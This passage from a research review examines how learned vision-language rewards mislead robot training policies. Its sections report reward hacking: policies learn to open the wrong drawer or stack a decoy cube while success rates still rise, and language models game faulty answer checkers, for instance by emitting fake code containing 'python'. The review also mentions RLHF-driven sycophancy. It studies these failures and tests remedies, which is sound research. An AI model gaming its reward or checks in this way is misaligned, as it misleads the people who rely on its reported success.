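Rocamonde and colleagues expected larger and more capable models to overcome most of the limitations they had seen in CLIP, including difficulty with small differences in pose, weak spatial reasoning and poor performance on unrealistic graphics. Baumli and colleagues similarly hoped that better models would make it possible to train agents for many tasks without fine-tuning the reward model.

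The forecast looks largely right for judging finished rollouts. In Liang and colleagues' tests, GPT-6.1 Sol's final scores identified the most complete rollout of a task in at least three quarters of cases, while random choice would be right less than half the time. Memmel and colleagues tested tasks that need much finer judgement than recognising a kneeling figure, such as building a tower of exactly five blocks or pressing a key when only a small change on the screen shows success. On these tasks, D&A had a ranking score of 0.672 with Gemini 3 Flash and 0.790 with GPT-6 Astra. Both sets of tests use robot arms, so they don't show whether the newer models could also teach the humanoid to cross its arms.

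General-purpose models have also become fairly good at judging only what an instruction asks for. Liang and colleagues showed models videos of unfinished tasks, with either the full instruction or a narrower one that the robot had already fulfilled. Given the whole video, the general-purpose models usually scored the narrower instruction higher, as they should. Several robot-trained models did so less than half the time.

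The forecast has been less accurate for rewards given during a rollout. Among the models that used a single camera, GPT-6.1 Sol had the highest F1 score for detecting lost progress, but it was only 0.366. The general-purpose models were fairly responsive when a robot dropped an object, but barely responded when it put the object in the wrong place. Even the three models that were best at comparing two moments tended to report progress when the robot completed an action that didn't advance the task. None of the models could report that the camera view was insufficient.

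The newest models are also still biased towards success. With a plain prompt, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon gave high scores to some failed attempts. Memmel and colleagues got more accurate scores for these attempts by having the models describe the video first. Evidently, the models could extract more information from the video than their direct scores reflected.

Liang and colleagues conclude that scale alone won't close these gaps. The flat results for robot-trained models support this conclusion, but Claude Opus 5.5's large lead over Haiku 5.5 suggests that more capable general-purpose models will keep improving. The forecast seems to have been right about the direction but too optimistic about how many failures would disappear by now.

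Some errors come from the task description rather than a lack of capability. Rocamonde and colleagues warned that a reward will be wrong if the description leaves out something the person wants. A better model may guess the missing detail more often, but it can't reliably work out how much grass to dig up from an instruction that gives no amount. The researchers expected this problem to grow as tasks became more complex, and suggested using a model that can discuss the task with the user before training begins.

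## Why do mistaken rewards derail learning?

Huang and colleagues argue that false positives do more harm than false negatives, because a false positive can lead the policy to repeat a mistake, while a false negative only leaves a success unrewarded. They use this to explain why agents trained on image-text similarity often do worse than agents with no language guidance.

In one set of experiments, an agent plays a game using a written walkthrough with instructions such as "climb down the middle ladder". A contrastive model measures how closely the agent's recent behaviour matches the current instruction, and this similarity is added to the game's own reward. Once the rewards for one instruction add up to 2.0, the program moves on to the next.

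If the rewards are correct, a walkthrough can save a lot of searching. Huang and colleagues compare learning without reward to a random walk, which takes about D² steps to cover a distance D. If the walkthrough divides that distance into ten equal subtasks, each takes about (D/10)² steps, for a total of about D²/10.

### Two faults of cosine similarity

The first fault, which Huang and colleagues call state entanglement, is that a rollout can closely resemble the instruction and still end in the wrong state. For example, "take the red pill" and "take the blue pill" differ by only one word, so their vectors may be close together, and an agent that takes the wrong pill can still get a high score.

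The second fault, composition insensitivity, concerns instructions with several steps. "Tidy the room before leaving" requires two actions in a fixed order, but cosine similarity may give a high score to an agent that leaves without tidying, or that leaves first and comes back to tidy. The walkthrough keeps the instructions in order, but it can't enforce the order of steps within a single instruction. In the platform game Montezuma's Revenge, agents collected rewards for the easiest part of an instruction, such as moving in the right direction, and skipped the difficult action that needed good timing.

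To test for both faults, the team took recordings with matching instructions and altered them in four ways:

- They played the recording backwards.
- They negated the instruction, for example by putting "do not" in front of it.
- They joined two recordings and their two instructions, then swapped the order of either the recordings or the instructions.
- They joined two pairs in the same way, then removed one of the recordings or one of the instructions.

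The altered pairs no longer matched, but the models still gave them high scores in all three games tested. These models were not zero-shot, as the team had fine-tuned them on about 80,000 pairs each for two of the games and about 300 for Montezuma's Revenge. The team had included similar altered pairs as examples of mismatches to remove these faults, but the faults remained.

### Worse than novelty alone

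The team then trained agents with two of these reward models. Pixl2R scores only the latest frame, so it can't check the order of earlier steps, while ELLM- scores a series of frames. For comparison, they trained other agents with DEIR, which rewards novelty to encourage exploration and doesn't use the instructions.

Besides Montezuma's Revenge, the games were MiniGrid, where the agent had to touch objects in the right order, and Crafter, a survival game. The scores below combine the success rates on all of a game's subtasks, so they are comparable only within a column.

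| Rewards added to the game's own | Montezuma's Revenge | MiniGrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| Novelty | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| Pixl2R | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| ELLM- | 0.150 | 19.4 | 10.8 |
| Novelty and Pixl2R | 0.176 | 17.3 | 10.4 |
| Novelty and ELLM- | 0.178 | 30.9 | 11.8 |

The harm is clearest in MiniGrid, where adding Pixl2R's similarity reward to the novelty reward cut the score from 55.5 to 17.3. The similarity reward was therefore misleading the agent. The reward models also missed many real successes there, probably because MiniGrid's flat diagrams are hard for CLIP.

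The other two games are weaker evidence. In Montezuma's Revenge all the scores are tiny, because the agents trained for 8 million frames in a game that takes about a billion to master. In Crafter the walkthrough was a problem because it led the agent towards a diamond but had no instructions for zombie attacks. No agent that followed it did as well as one with only the game's own reward.

In Montezuma's Revenge, maps of where the agents collected rewards showed that they earned them across large areas, including for falling off cliffs. Good results on recorded data didn't prevent such problems. On held-out Crafter recordings, about 98 percent of the pairs the models accepted were real matches, but an agent in training produces behaviour that the recordings don't contain.

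### Isolating the two kinds of error

Real reward models make both kinds of error at once. To separate them, the team wrote simulated reward models that read the agent's position directly from Montezuma's Revenge. The agent had to leave through a particular door. The novelty reward in this test came from RND, another exploration method. A higher area under the learning curve means the agent earned more reward sooner.

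| Added rewards | Area under the learning curve | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | all failed | 0% |
| Perfect instruction reward | 0.287 | 100% |
| Novelty | 0.550 | 100% |
| Novelty and perfect instruction reward | 0.608 | 100% |
| Novelty, with small instruction rewards near each target too | 0.183 | 73.3% |
| Novelty, with instruction rewards in any order | 0.051 | 16.7% |

Rewarding agents for following instructions in any order harmed learning the most. Agents kept pursuing the reward for the last instruction, "walk left to the door", without first fetching the key that opens it. Completing every step would still have earned the most reward, but few agents discovered this in the time available.

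Huang and colleagues treat the novelty-only agent as the extreme case of false negatives, since it never gets a reward for following an instruction. It did far better than the two agents with false positives. But this comparison favours their conclusion, because the novelty reward alone was enough to solve the task. Without the novelty reward, the agent with no instruction reward failed every time and the agent with a perfect one always succeeded, so missing every success was very harmful when the agent had no other guidance.

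In a further test, the team either removed a percentage of the correct rewards or added a one-off reward of 0.1 at the same percentage of locations on the map. Removing rewards did less harm. However, the same percentage meant many more added rewards than removed ones, because a map has many more locations than the walkthrough has subgoals.

### The theoretical argument

The theory behind the claim comes from Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021), in *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*. They study agents that have a heuristic h(s), a guess at the value of each state. The agent learns from a modified reward and a smaller discount factor:

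r̃ = r + (1 − λ)γ E[h(s′)], with discount factor λγ

Here s′ is the next state, and λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the agent relies on its own experience instead of the heuristic. At λ = 1 the heuristic has no effect, and at λ = 0 the agent looks only one step ahead.

The performance gap is the best possible value from the start minus the value the agent's policy achieves. Cheng and colleagues split it into regret, which comes from not fully solving the modified problem, and bias, which comes from solving the modified problem instead of the real one. The bias has an upper bound:

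bias ≤ (1 − λ)γ (U + O)

- U adds up V* − h, the amount by which the heuristic underestimates the true optimal value V*, along the path of the best policy.
- O adds up h − Ṽ*, the amount by which the heuristic exceeds the optimal value Ṽ* of the modified problem, along the path of the agent's own policy.

Both sums discount later steps. The best policy's path stays the same throughout training, but the agent's path changes. If the heuristic overrates a dead end, the agent goes there more often, which makes O larger. Underestimates don't attract the agent.

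Cheng and colleagues show that O is never positive if every state satisfies

max over actions of { r + γ E[h(s′)] } ≥ h(s)

This means a state's score can't be higher than what the agent could expect from its best next step, judged by the scores of the states that follow. When this condition holds, the bias depends only on U. A single overestimate can break the condition, as Huang and colleagues prove. If h(s) is above the true value of s and the following states are not overestimated, the left side is at most that true value, so it is less than h(s).

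### What the argument assumes

To apply this result, Huang and colleagues assume that the only true reward comes at the goal and that the similarity reward works as an estimate of value. They also assume that every route to the goal must include the steps in the walkthrough. An agent that gets credit for a step it hasn't done must go back and do it, so it is farther from the goal than its score indicates.

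This last assumption failed in the paper's own experiment. The novelty-only agent skipped two steps of the walkthrough, the ladder and the conveyor belt, and jumped straight to a rope. A mistaken reward for climbing the ladder doesn't necessarily overstate an agent's progress if the agent doesn't need the ladder.

The theory also shows less than it may seem to. Breaking the condition removes one guarantee, but it doesn't prove that the agent will learn more slowly. Huang and colleagues say that false positives leave the bias without an upper bound, but Cheng and colleagues give another bound that covers errors in both directions. If no score is off by more than ε, the bias is at most

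ε(1 − λγ)² / (1 − γ)²

With γ at 0.99 and λ at 0.9, this bound is about 119 times ε, which is too loose to be very useful in practice. Cheng and colleagues also prove that adding the same amount to every score changes nothing, so overrating all states equally is harmless.

False negatives can break the condition too. Suppose a state has a correct score of 0.8, but the model misses the success in the next state and gives it 0. No score is too high, but the best next step now scores below 0.8. A heuristic that misses only some successes may therefore break the condition, even though a heuristic of 0 everywhere satisfies it.

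### When a missed success is worse

In this invented example, an agent must choose between a key it needs and a dead end it can return from. It goes to whichever has the higher score.

| Scores | Key | Dead end | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.9 | 0.5 | Key |
| Key underrated | 0.6 | 0.5 | Key |
| Dead end overrated | 0.9 | 1.0 | Dead end |
| Key missed | 0 | 0.5 | Dead end |
| Everything missed | 0 | 0 | No preference |

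Moderately underestimating the key does no harm here, but missing it completely is as bad as overrating the dead end. If the model misses every success, the agent has to rely on luck or some other reward. False negatives are most dangerous when successes are rare and the model consistently misses the same kind of success.

Experiments with language models suggest the same. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained models on arithmetic with deliberately faulty answer checkers. When a checker rejected correct answers in a common format, the models learned more slowly but reached a similar level. Accepting wrong answers did more lasting damage. One checker accepted any answer containing the word "python". The model learned to write imitation code followed by an arbitrary number, and its accuracy fell almost to zero.

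Even a checker that rejected every answer in English only delayed learning, because one model switched to Chinese. But if a checker rejected every answer in a whole subject, the model would have no way around it and could learn nothing in that subject. Similarly, a robot couldn't learn to open a drawer if the camera angle always made the open drawer look shut. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty checkers, reports that false negatives from ordinary rule-based checkers can also lower final performance.

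The checker's overall error rate was a poor predictor of how well the model learned. Egashira and colleagues had one checker accept wrong answers within a certain distance of the right one, above or below. When they had it accept wrong answers on only one side, it accepted fewer at first, but the model ended up worse, probably because the errors now all pushed it in the same direction.

Credit for partial success can be useful, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge, if it doesn't overstate the value of a half-finished task. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), a theoretical study of language-model training, adds that rewarding partly correct answers can hold back learning if the starting policy is much more likely to produce them than fully correct ones.

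### A smaller reward, given once

Huang and colleagues' remedy is BiMI, short for binary mutual information. It replaces the continuous similarity reward with

R = max(B − p, 0)

B is 1 if the similarity passes a threshold and 0 otherwise, and p is the share of steps at which the same instruction passed the threshold in the previous round of training. The agent gets the reward only once per instruction, and then the program moves on to the next.

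The team sets the threshold using matching pairs, so that at least 90 percent of them should pass. This limits false negatives but doesn't guarantee a limit on false positives, which depend on how highly the model scores mismatched behaviour. Guo and colleagues likewise used a confidence threshold to reduce a generative model's false positives.

Subtracting p is a simplified form of mutual information, which measures how much the agent's behaviour reveals about which instruction it is following. If "climb the ladder" passes at 40 percent of steps, a pass reveals little about which instruction the agent is following, and the reward drops to 0.6. At 2 percent of steps, the reward is 0.98.

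| Reward | Montezuma's Revenge | MiniGrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixl2R, threshold only | 0.137 | 31.2 | 10.7 |
| Pixl2R, full BiMI | 0.162 | 37.5 | 7.95 |
| Pixl2R, full BiMI and novelty | 0.267 | 57.7 | 11.0 |
| ELLM-, threshold only | 0.151 | 29.7 | 11.1 |
| ELLM-, full BiMI | 0.156 | 33.6 | 9.42 |
| ELLM-, full BiMI and novelty | 0.279 | 56.2 | 13.1 |

In MiniGrid, BiMI tripled Pixl2R's score from 12.4 to 37.5, well below the 55.5 that novelty achieved alone. Combining BiMI with novelty brought almost no further gain. In Montezuma's Revenge, the combination beat novelty alone by 53 to 60 percent, BiMI's best result. In Crafter, subtracting p made the agents worse. They have to drink water repeatedly to survive, and BiMI reduces the reward for frequent events.

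### Correcting the reward during training

BiMI leaves the similarity model unchanged, while Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *FuRL*, adjust the model's output as the agent learns. They call vision-language rewards "fuzzy" because they capture the rough meaning of a task but get details wrong. In one simulated task, a robot arm that had to open a door moved to where the gripper would be once the door was open and stayed there, without ever touching the handle. It never succeeded during training, so the true reward for success couldn't correct it.

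FuRL gives the agent this success reward plus 0.05 times the similarity between the image and the instruction. The similarity comes from LIV, which stays frozen, with two small trainable networks that adjust its image and text vectors. Training has two stages:

1. Before the first success, two policies take turns controlling the arm within each episode. One learns from both rewards and the other only from the success reward, so the second can move the arm away from places where the similarity reward has trapped the first. Meanwhile, the small networks learn to give higher scores to images closer to a picture of the goal.
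2. Once there are successful rollouts, the networks learn to score their images above those from failures, and later images in a success above earlier ones. The second policy stops after the agent has collected 2,500 images from successes.

The table shows the percentage success rates on simulated Meta-World tasks, averaged over five training runs. The last column covers ten tasks, including the four shown.

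| Method | Press a button | Open a door | Open a drawer | Push an object | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success reward only | 0 | 50 | 20 | 0 | 37 |
| With LIV's similarity | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 28 |
| With similarity and the second policy | 60 | 80 | 40 | 0 | 54 |
| Full FuRL | 100 | 100 | 80 | 80 | 76 |

LIV's similarity made the agent worse on average, as in Huang and colleagues' experiments. The second policy more than made up for this, and adjusting the similarity helped further. But the harm depends on the model and the task, since adding CLIP's similarity left the average almost unchanged at 38 percent.

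FuRL needs a true success reward, which robots often lack, and it can't learn to recognise success until the agent has succeeded. No method solved the two tasks that required grasping an object and then moving it to a target. FuRL trains only the two small networks, so it largely avoids the problem Huang and colleagues raise, that fine-tuning a large model during reinforcement learning takes too much compute.

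### A generative judge and a nut that never reaches its peg

Generative models can mislead a policy in the same way. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* gives an example in which a simulated robot arm has to pick up a nut and place it on a peg. Qwen3-VL-8B watched the rollout and decided at every step whether the task was complete, and its answers were the policy's only reward. Over five training runs the predicted reward climbed, but the robot never once put the nut on the peg. (A policy can also exploit a reward while its true success is still rising, which is harder to notice.)

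The model's errors on recorded demonstrations show how this could happen. It was almost nine times as likely to reward an unfinished clip as a finished one, often when the robot had only picked up the nut. At its false positive rate of 5.3 percent, it would give about five mistaken rewards in an episode of 100 unfinished steps. The team had the model judge every step to make the problem easy to see, but in the main experiments it judged each episode once, at the end.

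Those experiments also offer some of the best evidence that false positives do more harm than missed successes. On the can and square-nut tasks, Demo2Reward's rewritten instructions eliminated false positives on the demonstrations but made the model miss many more successes. Policies still learned better with the rewritten instructions. However, these policies also learned from demonstrations, so they could do without many rewards that a policy learning from scratch might have needed.

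## Can a policy exploit a reward that looks accurate?

Before relying on a reward model, researchers usually check that it scores successes above failures, and then that the policy succeeds more often as it trains. The second check would have revealed the failure of the robot that never put the nut on its peg, because its success rate stayed at zero. *CriticHack* (Luo et al.) shows that both checks can pass while the policy learns to make a particular mistake more often.

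Their main test is opening the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer is already partly open. The simulator classifies each rollout as a success, a wrong-object failure, or an other failure. In a wrong-object failure, the task fails and the robot pulls the upper drawer more than 20 mm further out. All remaining failures count as other failures, and in most of these the robot achieves very little.

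The starting policy, trained only on demonstrations, succeeded in 17.2 percent of 512 test rollouts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1 percent. The team then trained it by reinforcement learning with each of four rewards, keeping the task, the algorithm and the amount of training the same. The table shows the changes in percentage points, averaged over three to five training runs per reward.

| Reward during training | Success | Wrong-object failures |
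|---|---|---|
| Simulator's measurement of the middle drawer | +13.9 | +1.6 |
| Robometer's success probability | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B's grade | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer, with its developers' own training recipe | +5.7 | +11.1 |

Wrong-object failures increased in every run that used a learned reward. Only the reward differed, so it must be the cause. The team later compared Robometer with the simulator's measurement again, using three more runs of each, and got much the same result.

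Over all eight runs, training with Robometer reduced failures other than wrong-object failures by 20.1 points, and training with the simulator's measurement reduced them by 16.4. Nearly all of these failures became successes with the simulator's measurement, but with Robometer about half became successes and the rest became wrong-object failures.

Baumli and colleagues checked for reward hacking by looking for a fall in the true reward, and saw none within their training budget. The same check would have found none here, because the success rate rose from 17 to 27 percent.

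The effect was smaller for a second starting policy on a different drawer layout. Training with Robometer raised success by 8.4 points and wrong-object failures by 3.8 points, while training with a ground-truth reward slightly reduced these failures. The starting policy had already trained on rewards from RoboReward and Robometer, so this was a less clean test.

The effect also appeared on a real robot. Luo and colleagues built a cabinet to match the simulated one and ran the policies on a Franka arm without further training, with 120 attempts per condition. Wrong-object failures rose from 8.3 percent with the starting policy to 24.2 percent after training with Robometer, compared with 10.0 percent after training with the simulator's measurement. Success rose from 10.8 percent to 17.5 percent with Robometer and 20.0 percent with the simulator's measurement. The policy trained with Robometer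 opened the wrong drawer more often than the right one. The 14.2-point difference in wrong-object failures between the two rewards has a wide 95 percent interval, from about 4 to 25 points, but it is in the same direction as in simulation.

### Why the accuracy check passed

The AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is a common measure of how well a score separates two groups. Here it equals the chance that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. Perfect separation gives an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

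On the starting policy's rollouts, Robometer had an AUROC of 0.850, which looks good. Against other failures alone it was 0.914, but against wrong-object failures it was only 0.539, barely better than guessing. The overall figure is a weighted average of the two:

AUROC = λ × AUROC(wrong-object) + (1 − λ) × AUROC(other)

where λ is the share of failures that are wrong-object failures. The starting policy had 72 of these among its 424 failures, so λ is 0.17 and

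0.17 × 0.539 + 0.83 × 0.914 = 0.850

The overall AUROC would still have been 0.76 even if Robometer had scored every wrong-object failure above every success. Something close to this happened in the study with the second starting policy. Over 20,992 rollouts from before, during and after training, the overall AUROC was 0.813, but the AUROC for successes against wrong-object failures was 0.372. This means that opening the wrong drawer usually scored higher than opening the right one.

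Luo and colleagues rescored stored videos with different instructions to test whether Robometer's scores depend on which drawer the instruction names. The table shows the average scores.

| Instruction | Robot opened the middle drawer | Robot opened only the upper drawer |
|---|---|---|
| "Open the middle drawer" | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| "Open the top drawer" | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| "Pick up the cup" | 0.01 | 0.02 |

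Robometer's scores drop sharply when the instruction describes an unrelated task, but naming the top drawer doesn't make the top-drawer videos score higher. Robometer can therefore recognise the kind of task without connecting the instruction to the right drawer. RoboReward-8B, from Lee and colleagues, had the same problem. When the instruction was to open the top drawer, it gave an average grade of 4.91 out of 5 to rollouts that opened the middle drawer and 4.83 to rollouts that opened the top one.

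Robometer did much better when Liang and colleagues paired videos with instructions for other tasks, probably because two drawers in one cabinet differ mainly in position.

### How training changes the mix of outcomes

Luo and colleagues explain the increase with a standard result about reinforcement learning that penalises departures from the starting policy. The algorithm maximises

E[r] − β KL(π ‖ π₀)

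Here r is a rollout's reward, π₀ is the starting policy and π is the trained one. The KL divergence measures how far π's rollouts depart from those of π₀, and β sets how heavily the algorithm penalises the difference. If the policy could adopt any mix of rollouts, the best one would be

π(τ) = π₀(τ) exp(r(τ)/β) / Z

where τ is a rollout and Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each rollout thus becomes more or less common according to the exponential of its reward. A larger 1/β means stronger optimisation.

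The starting policy's average Robometer scores were 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-object failures and about 0.18 for other failures. The table applies the formula with 1/β = 2, as if every rollout with the same outcome had the same score.

| Outcome | Starting share | Score | exp(2 × score) | Share × exponential | New share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17.2% | 0.64 | 3.60 | 0.619 | 30% |
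| Wrong-object failure | 14.1% | 0.61 | 3.39 | 0.478 | 23% |
| Other failure | 68.7% | 0.18 | 1.43 | 0.985 | 47% |

Dividing each product by their total, 2.08, gives the new shares. Success gains about 13 points, and wrong-object failures gain about 9 even though they score lower than successes. Both grow because they replace other failures, which score much lower.

When optimisation is weak, an outcome becomes more common exactly when its average reward is above the average for all rollouts. Here, wrong-object failures had an average reward of 0.61, compared with 0.32 for all rollouts. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia derived the same condition for when tuning a language model on human feedback makes it more inclined to agree with a user's false claims.

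Luo and colleagues also applied the formula to the individual scores, choosing β so that the average reward rose as much as it had in training. The formula predicted that success would rise by 9.7 points and wrong-object failures by 7.2. The measured increases over eight runs were 10.0 and 10.2, so the formula underestimated the rise in failures. It is only approximate, partly because it reweights rollouts the starting policy already produces, while real training also creates new behaviour.

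Under strong optimisation, the highest scores matter more than the averages. Of the 16 highest-scoring rollouts in the study with the second starting policy, 13 were wrong-object failures. The team tested the consequences in a more restricted experiment, where the algorithm could only choose which of 24 fixed noise sequences to feed into a frozen policy. In one run, wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54 out of 64 rollouts and successes fell from 12 to 4. Checking the success rate would have revealed the problem in this run, so the failure is hardest to notice when optimisation is moderate.

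The restricted experiments also show that the harm isn't inevitable. Across 29 settings that varied the task, the reward model, the algorithm and the colour of the wrong object, wrong-object failures clearly increased in 11. They increased in all five drawer runs with Robometer but in none of the six with LIV, the model that learned its distances from kitchen videos. In the 26 settings where the team could apply the formula, the predicted and measured changes in wrong-object failures had a rank correlation of 0.89.

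### Predictions made before training

Because it is easier to explain a result afterward than to predict it, Luo and colleagues moved to a second task and committed to their predictions before training. In this task, a simulated arm has to place a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a decoy cube nearby. The decoy is either blue or almost the same red as the first cube.

The starting policy chose a cube mostly by its position. If it learned to favour one position, it would stack the target more often and the decoy less often, or the other way round. The score for stacking the decoy therefore had to be compared with the score for stacking the target, not with the average rollout's score.

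Robometer turned out to prefer stacks made with the cube from the second of the two positions, whichever red cube stood there. The team tried three arrangements:

| Position of the target | Decoy | Score for stacking the decoy | Score for stacking the target | Prediction | Decoy stacks, before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Near-red | 0.67 | 0.55 | Increase | 20% → 69% |
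| Second | Near-red | 0.52 | 0.73 | No increase | 18% → 0% |
| First | Near-red or blue | 0.45 | 0.67 | No increase | 18% → 0% |

All three predictions were right. In the first arrangement, training on the simulator's success signal eliminated decoy stacks, so the task was learnable and the problem was Robometer's scores. In the other two, training with Robometer raised success to more than 80 percent. The first two arrangements differ only in which cube is in which position, so a researcher who tested only the second would have concluded that the reward was safe.

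The third arrangement is the most demanding test of the theory. Robometer still gave a higher reward for the decoy's position when the decoy was near-red, but a much higher reward for the target's when the decoy was blue. Because the policy chooses about the same position whatever the decoy's colour, the team pooled the two cases and correctly predicted that the policy would choose the target in both.

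### Checking a reward before training

The same reasoning gives a test that anyone can run before spending time on training:

1. Run the starting policy on the evaluation scenes.
2. Label each rollout as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score every rollout with the reward model.
4. Compare the average score of the wrong-object failures with that of the rollouts they could replace. If it is higher, expect training to make them more common.

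The test took between 120 and 512 rollouts in these studies, compared with 5,040 for one training run. If there is no simulator, a person can label the videos. On the real robot's starting rollouts, wrong-object failures averaged 0.59, compared with 0.10 for all rollouts, so the test would have given a clear warning there too.

The result matched the outcome of all nine studies in which the team trained the full policy, and the team had predicted seven of those outcomes in advance. But the studies share two tasks and several starting policies, so the nine matches are not independent.

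The last step also takes some judgement, because someone using the test has to know which behaviours the policy can swap for which others. In the drawer task, a wrong-object failure could replace any other rollout, so the right comparison was with the overall average. Comparing it with successes (0.61 against 0.64) would have given no warning. In the second stacking arrangement, comparing with the overall average would have given a false warning. Stacking the decoy scored 0.52, well above the average of 0.34, but decoy stacks disappeared because target stacks scored higher still. The test also covers only mistakes that someone has labelled and that the starting policy already makes.

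If the test gives a warning, optimising more gently doesn't solve the problem. Wrong-object failures rose steadily as the policy moved away from its starting point, so stopping early only reduces them. Subtracting the score for "open the top drawer" from the score for "open the middle drawer" made the ranking much worse, with an AUROC of 0.19 between successes and wrong-object failures, because the top-drawer instruction raises the scores of the wrong videos.

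A separate success classifier, trained on rollouts labelled by the simulator, raised success by 15.8 points in six runs from the second starting policy without increasing wrong-object failures. However, it needs new labels for each task, and avoiding those labels is a major reason to use a general reward model.

### Putting the other objects back

Luo and colleagues' other remedy needs no success labels. It removes the credit a robot gets for moving something the instruction doesn't name:

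1. The simulator saves its full state at each of the eight frames that the reward model will receive.
2. After the rollout, the program restores each saved state but puts every object the instruction doesn't name back where it started.
3. It renders the eight images again and gives them to Robometer with the original instruction.

If the robot has opened the upper drawer, the new images show that drawer in its original position and the middle one still shut, but if it has opened the middle drawer, they still show it open. On the starting policy's rollouts, using these images lowered the average score for wrong-object failures from 0.61 to 0.19, while the average for successes barely changed, from 0.64 to 0.61. The overall average was now 0.27, so the test predicted no increase.

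Training confirmed this. With the re-rendered reward, success at the drawer task rose by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures rose by 1.9, almost the same as with the simulator's measurement. In the stacking arrangement where decoy stacks had risen to 69 percent, decoy stacks fell to zero and success rose from 19 to 82 percent. On the real robot, policies trained with the re-rendered reward opened the wrong drawer in 10.8 percent of attempts and succeeded in 18.3 percent.

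Two controls support the explanation. When the program rendered the images again without moving anything back, wrong-object failures increased as before, so the second rendering didn't help by itself. The team also tried withholding the reward whenever an unnamed object moved by more than 1 mm. Successes on the drawer task fell from 88 to 25 out of 512, because the robot usually nudges another drawer even when it opens the right one.

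The remedy requires a simulator that can restore a past state. Policies trained in the simulator can work on a real robot, as these did, but a robot that learns directly in someone's kitchen can't use the method. The program also has to know which objects the instruction names. Re-rendering keeps the named object where the robot left it, so it would not correct a score that is too high for a half-open middle drawer.

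The evidence for the effect is also narrow. The team trained full policies on two simulated tasks and tested only the drawer task on a real robot. Both tasks placed a plausible wrong object next to the target, and both starting policies failed most of the time, so there were many low-scoring rollouts that wrong-object failures could replace. A policy that already succeeds 90 percent of the time produces far fewer low-scoring rollouts. By the same formula, its average reward would be close to that of a success, so a wrong-object failure would need a very high score to become more common.

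### Other tests under optimisation

Liang and colleagues counted false success signals while a real robot arm learned to put a bowl on the table. During about 40 minutes of practice, RoboReward's success signals were right 6 times and wrong 45 times, often because the robot had moved some other object. Robometer's, with a threshold of 0.6 on its success probability, were right 18 times and never wrong.

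The robot's success rate rose from 20 to 55 percent with RoboReward as the reward, even though almost nine in ten of RoboReward's success signals were mistaken. In this experiment, as in the drawer task, a rising success rate is therefore weak evidence that the reward is accurate.

Robometer's perfect record didn't carry over to the restricted drawer experiments, where the same threshold of 0.6 signalled success for 73 percent of the real successes and 89 percent of the wrong-object failures. It also responded earlier to the wrong drawer, at step 236 out of 300 on average, compared with step 295 for the right one. Robometer's training recipe penalizes the robot for every step until success, so an early false signal yields more reward than a late correct one. The results of the two experiments probably differ because a bowl looks unlike the other things on a table, while a drawer looks much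 like the one above it.

General-purpose models can fail in the same way. TOPReward did in the fruit task that Memmel and colleagues used, but the policy's low success rate made that failure easy to see.

*SOLE-R1* tested rewards under much stronger optimisation. Across 40 tasks in four simulators and on one real robot, policies started from random movements, without demonstrations or true rewards. For each task, the paper compared perceived success (the reward model's highest progress estimate in a rollout) with true success (the highest ground-truth reward). If perceived success was high but true success was low, the policy had exploited the reward. If both were low, the reward was probably too flat or noisy to learn from.

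With GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro as reward models, most failures were of the first kind. Policies trained with GPT-5 reached a 50 percent success rate on only 7 of the 40 tasks, and those trained with Gemini 3 Pro on only 5. The team also fine-tuned its own reward model, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL that writes out its reasoning before each progress estimate. Policies trained with it reached 50 percent on 24 tasks, and most of their failures were of the second kind. All the models tended to miss brief events, misjudge objects that were partly out of view, and give moderate scores when the gripper or object was only near the right place.

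The team normally trained its model on many clumsy and failed rollouts, which it made by inserting random movements into simulated demonstrations. When it used only expert videos and reversed copies of them, policies exploited the model much more often. For wrong-object failures, Luo and colleagues similarly recommend training reward models on videos of the right action performed on the wrong object, but they have not yet tested this.

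*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also studied the problem, but in vision-language models that are themselves the policy. It trained models with 2 to 32 billion parameters to answer questions about images, using automatic rewards such as keyword checks and judgements by other models. Rewards could rise while the answers failed to improve or became less faithful to the image. The reliability of the check mattered more than how much information it used. This fits the drawer results, where eight frames of video plainly showed which drawer had moved, but the reward model's score did not depend on which drawer it was.
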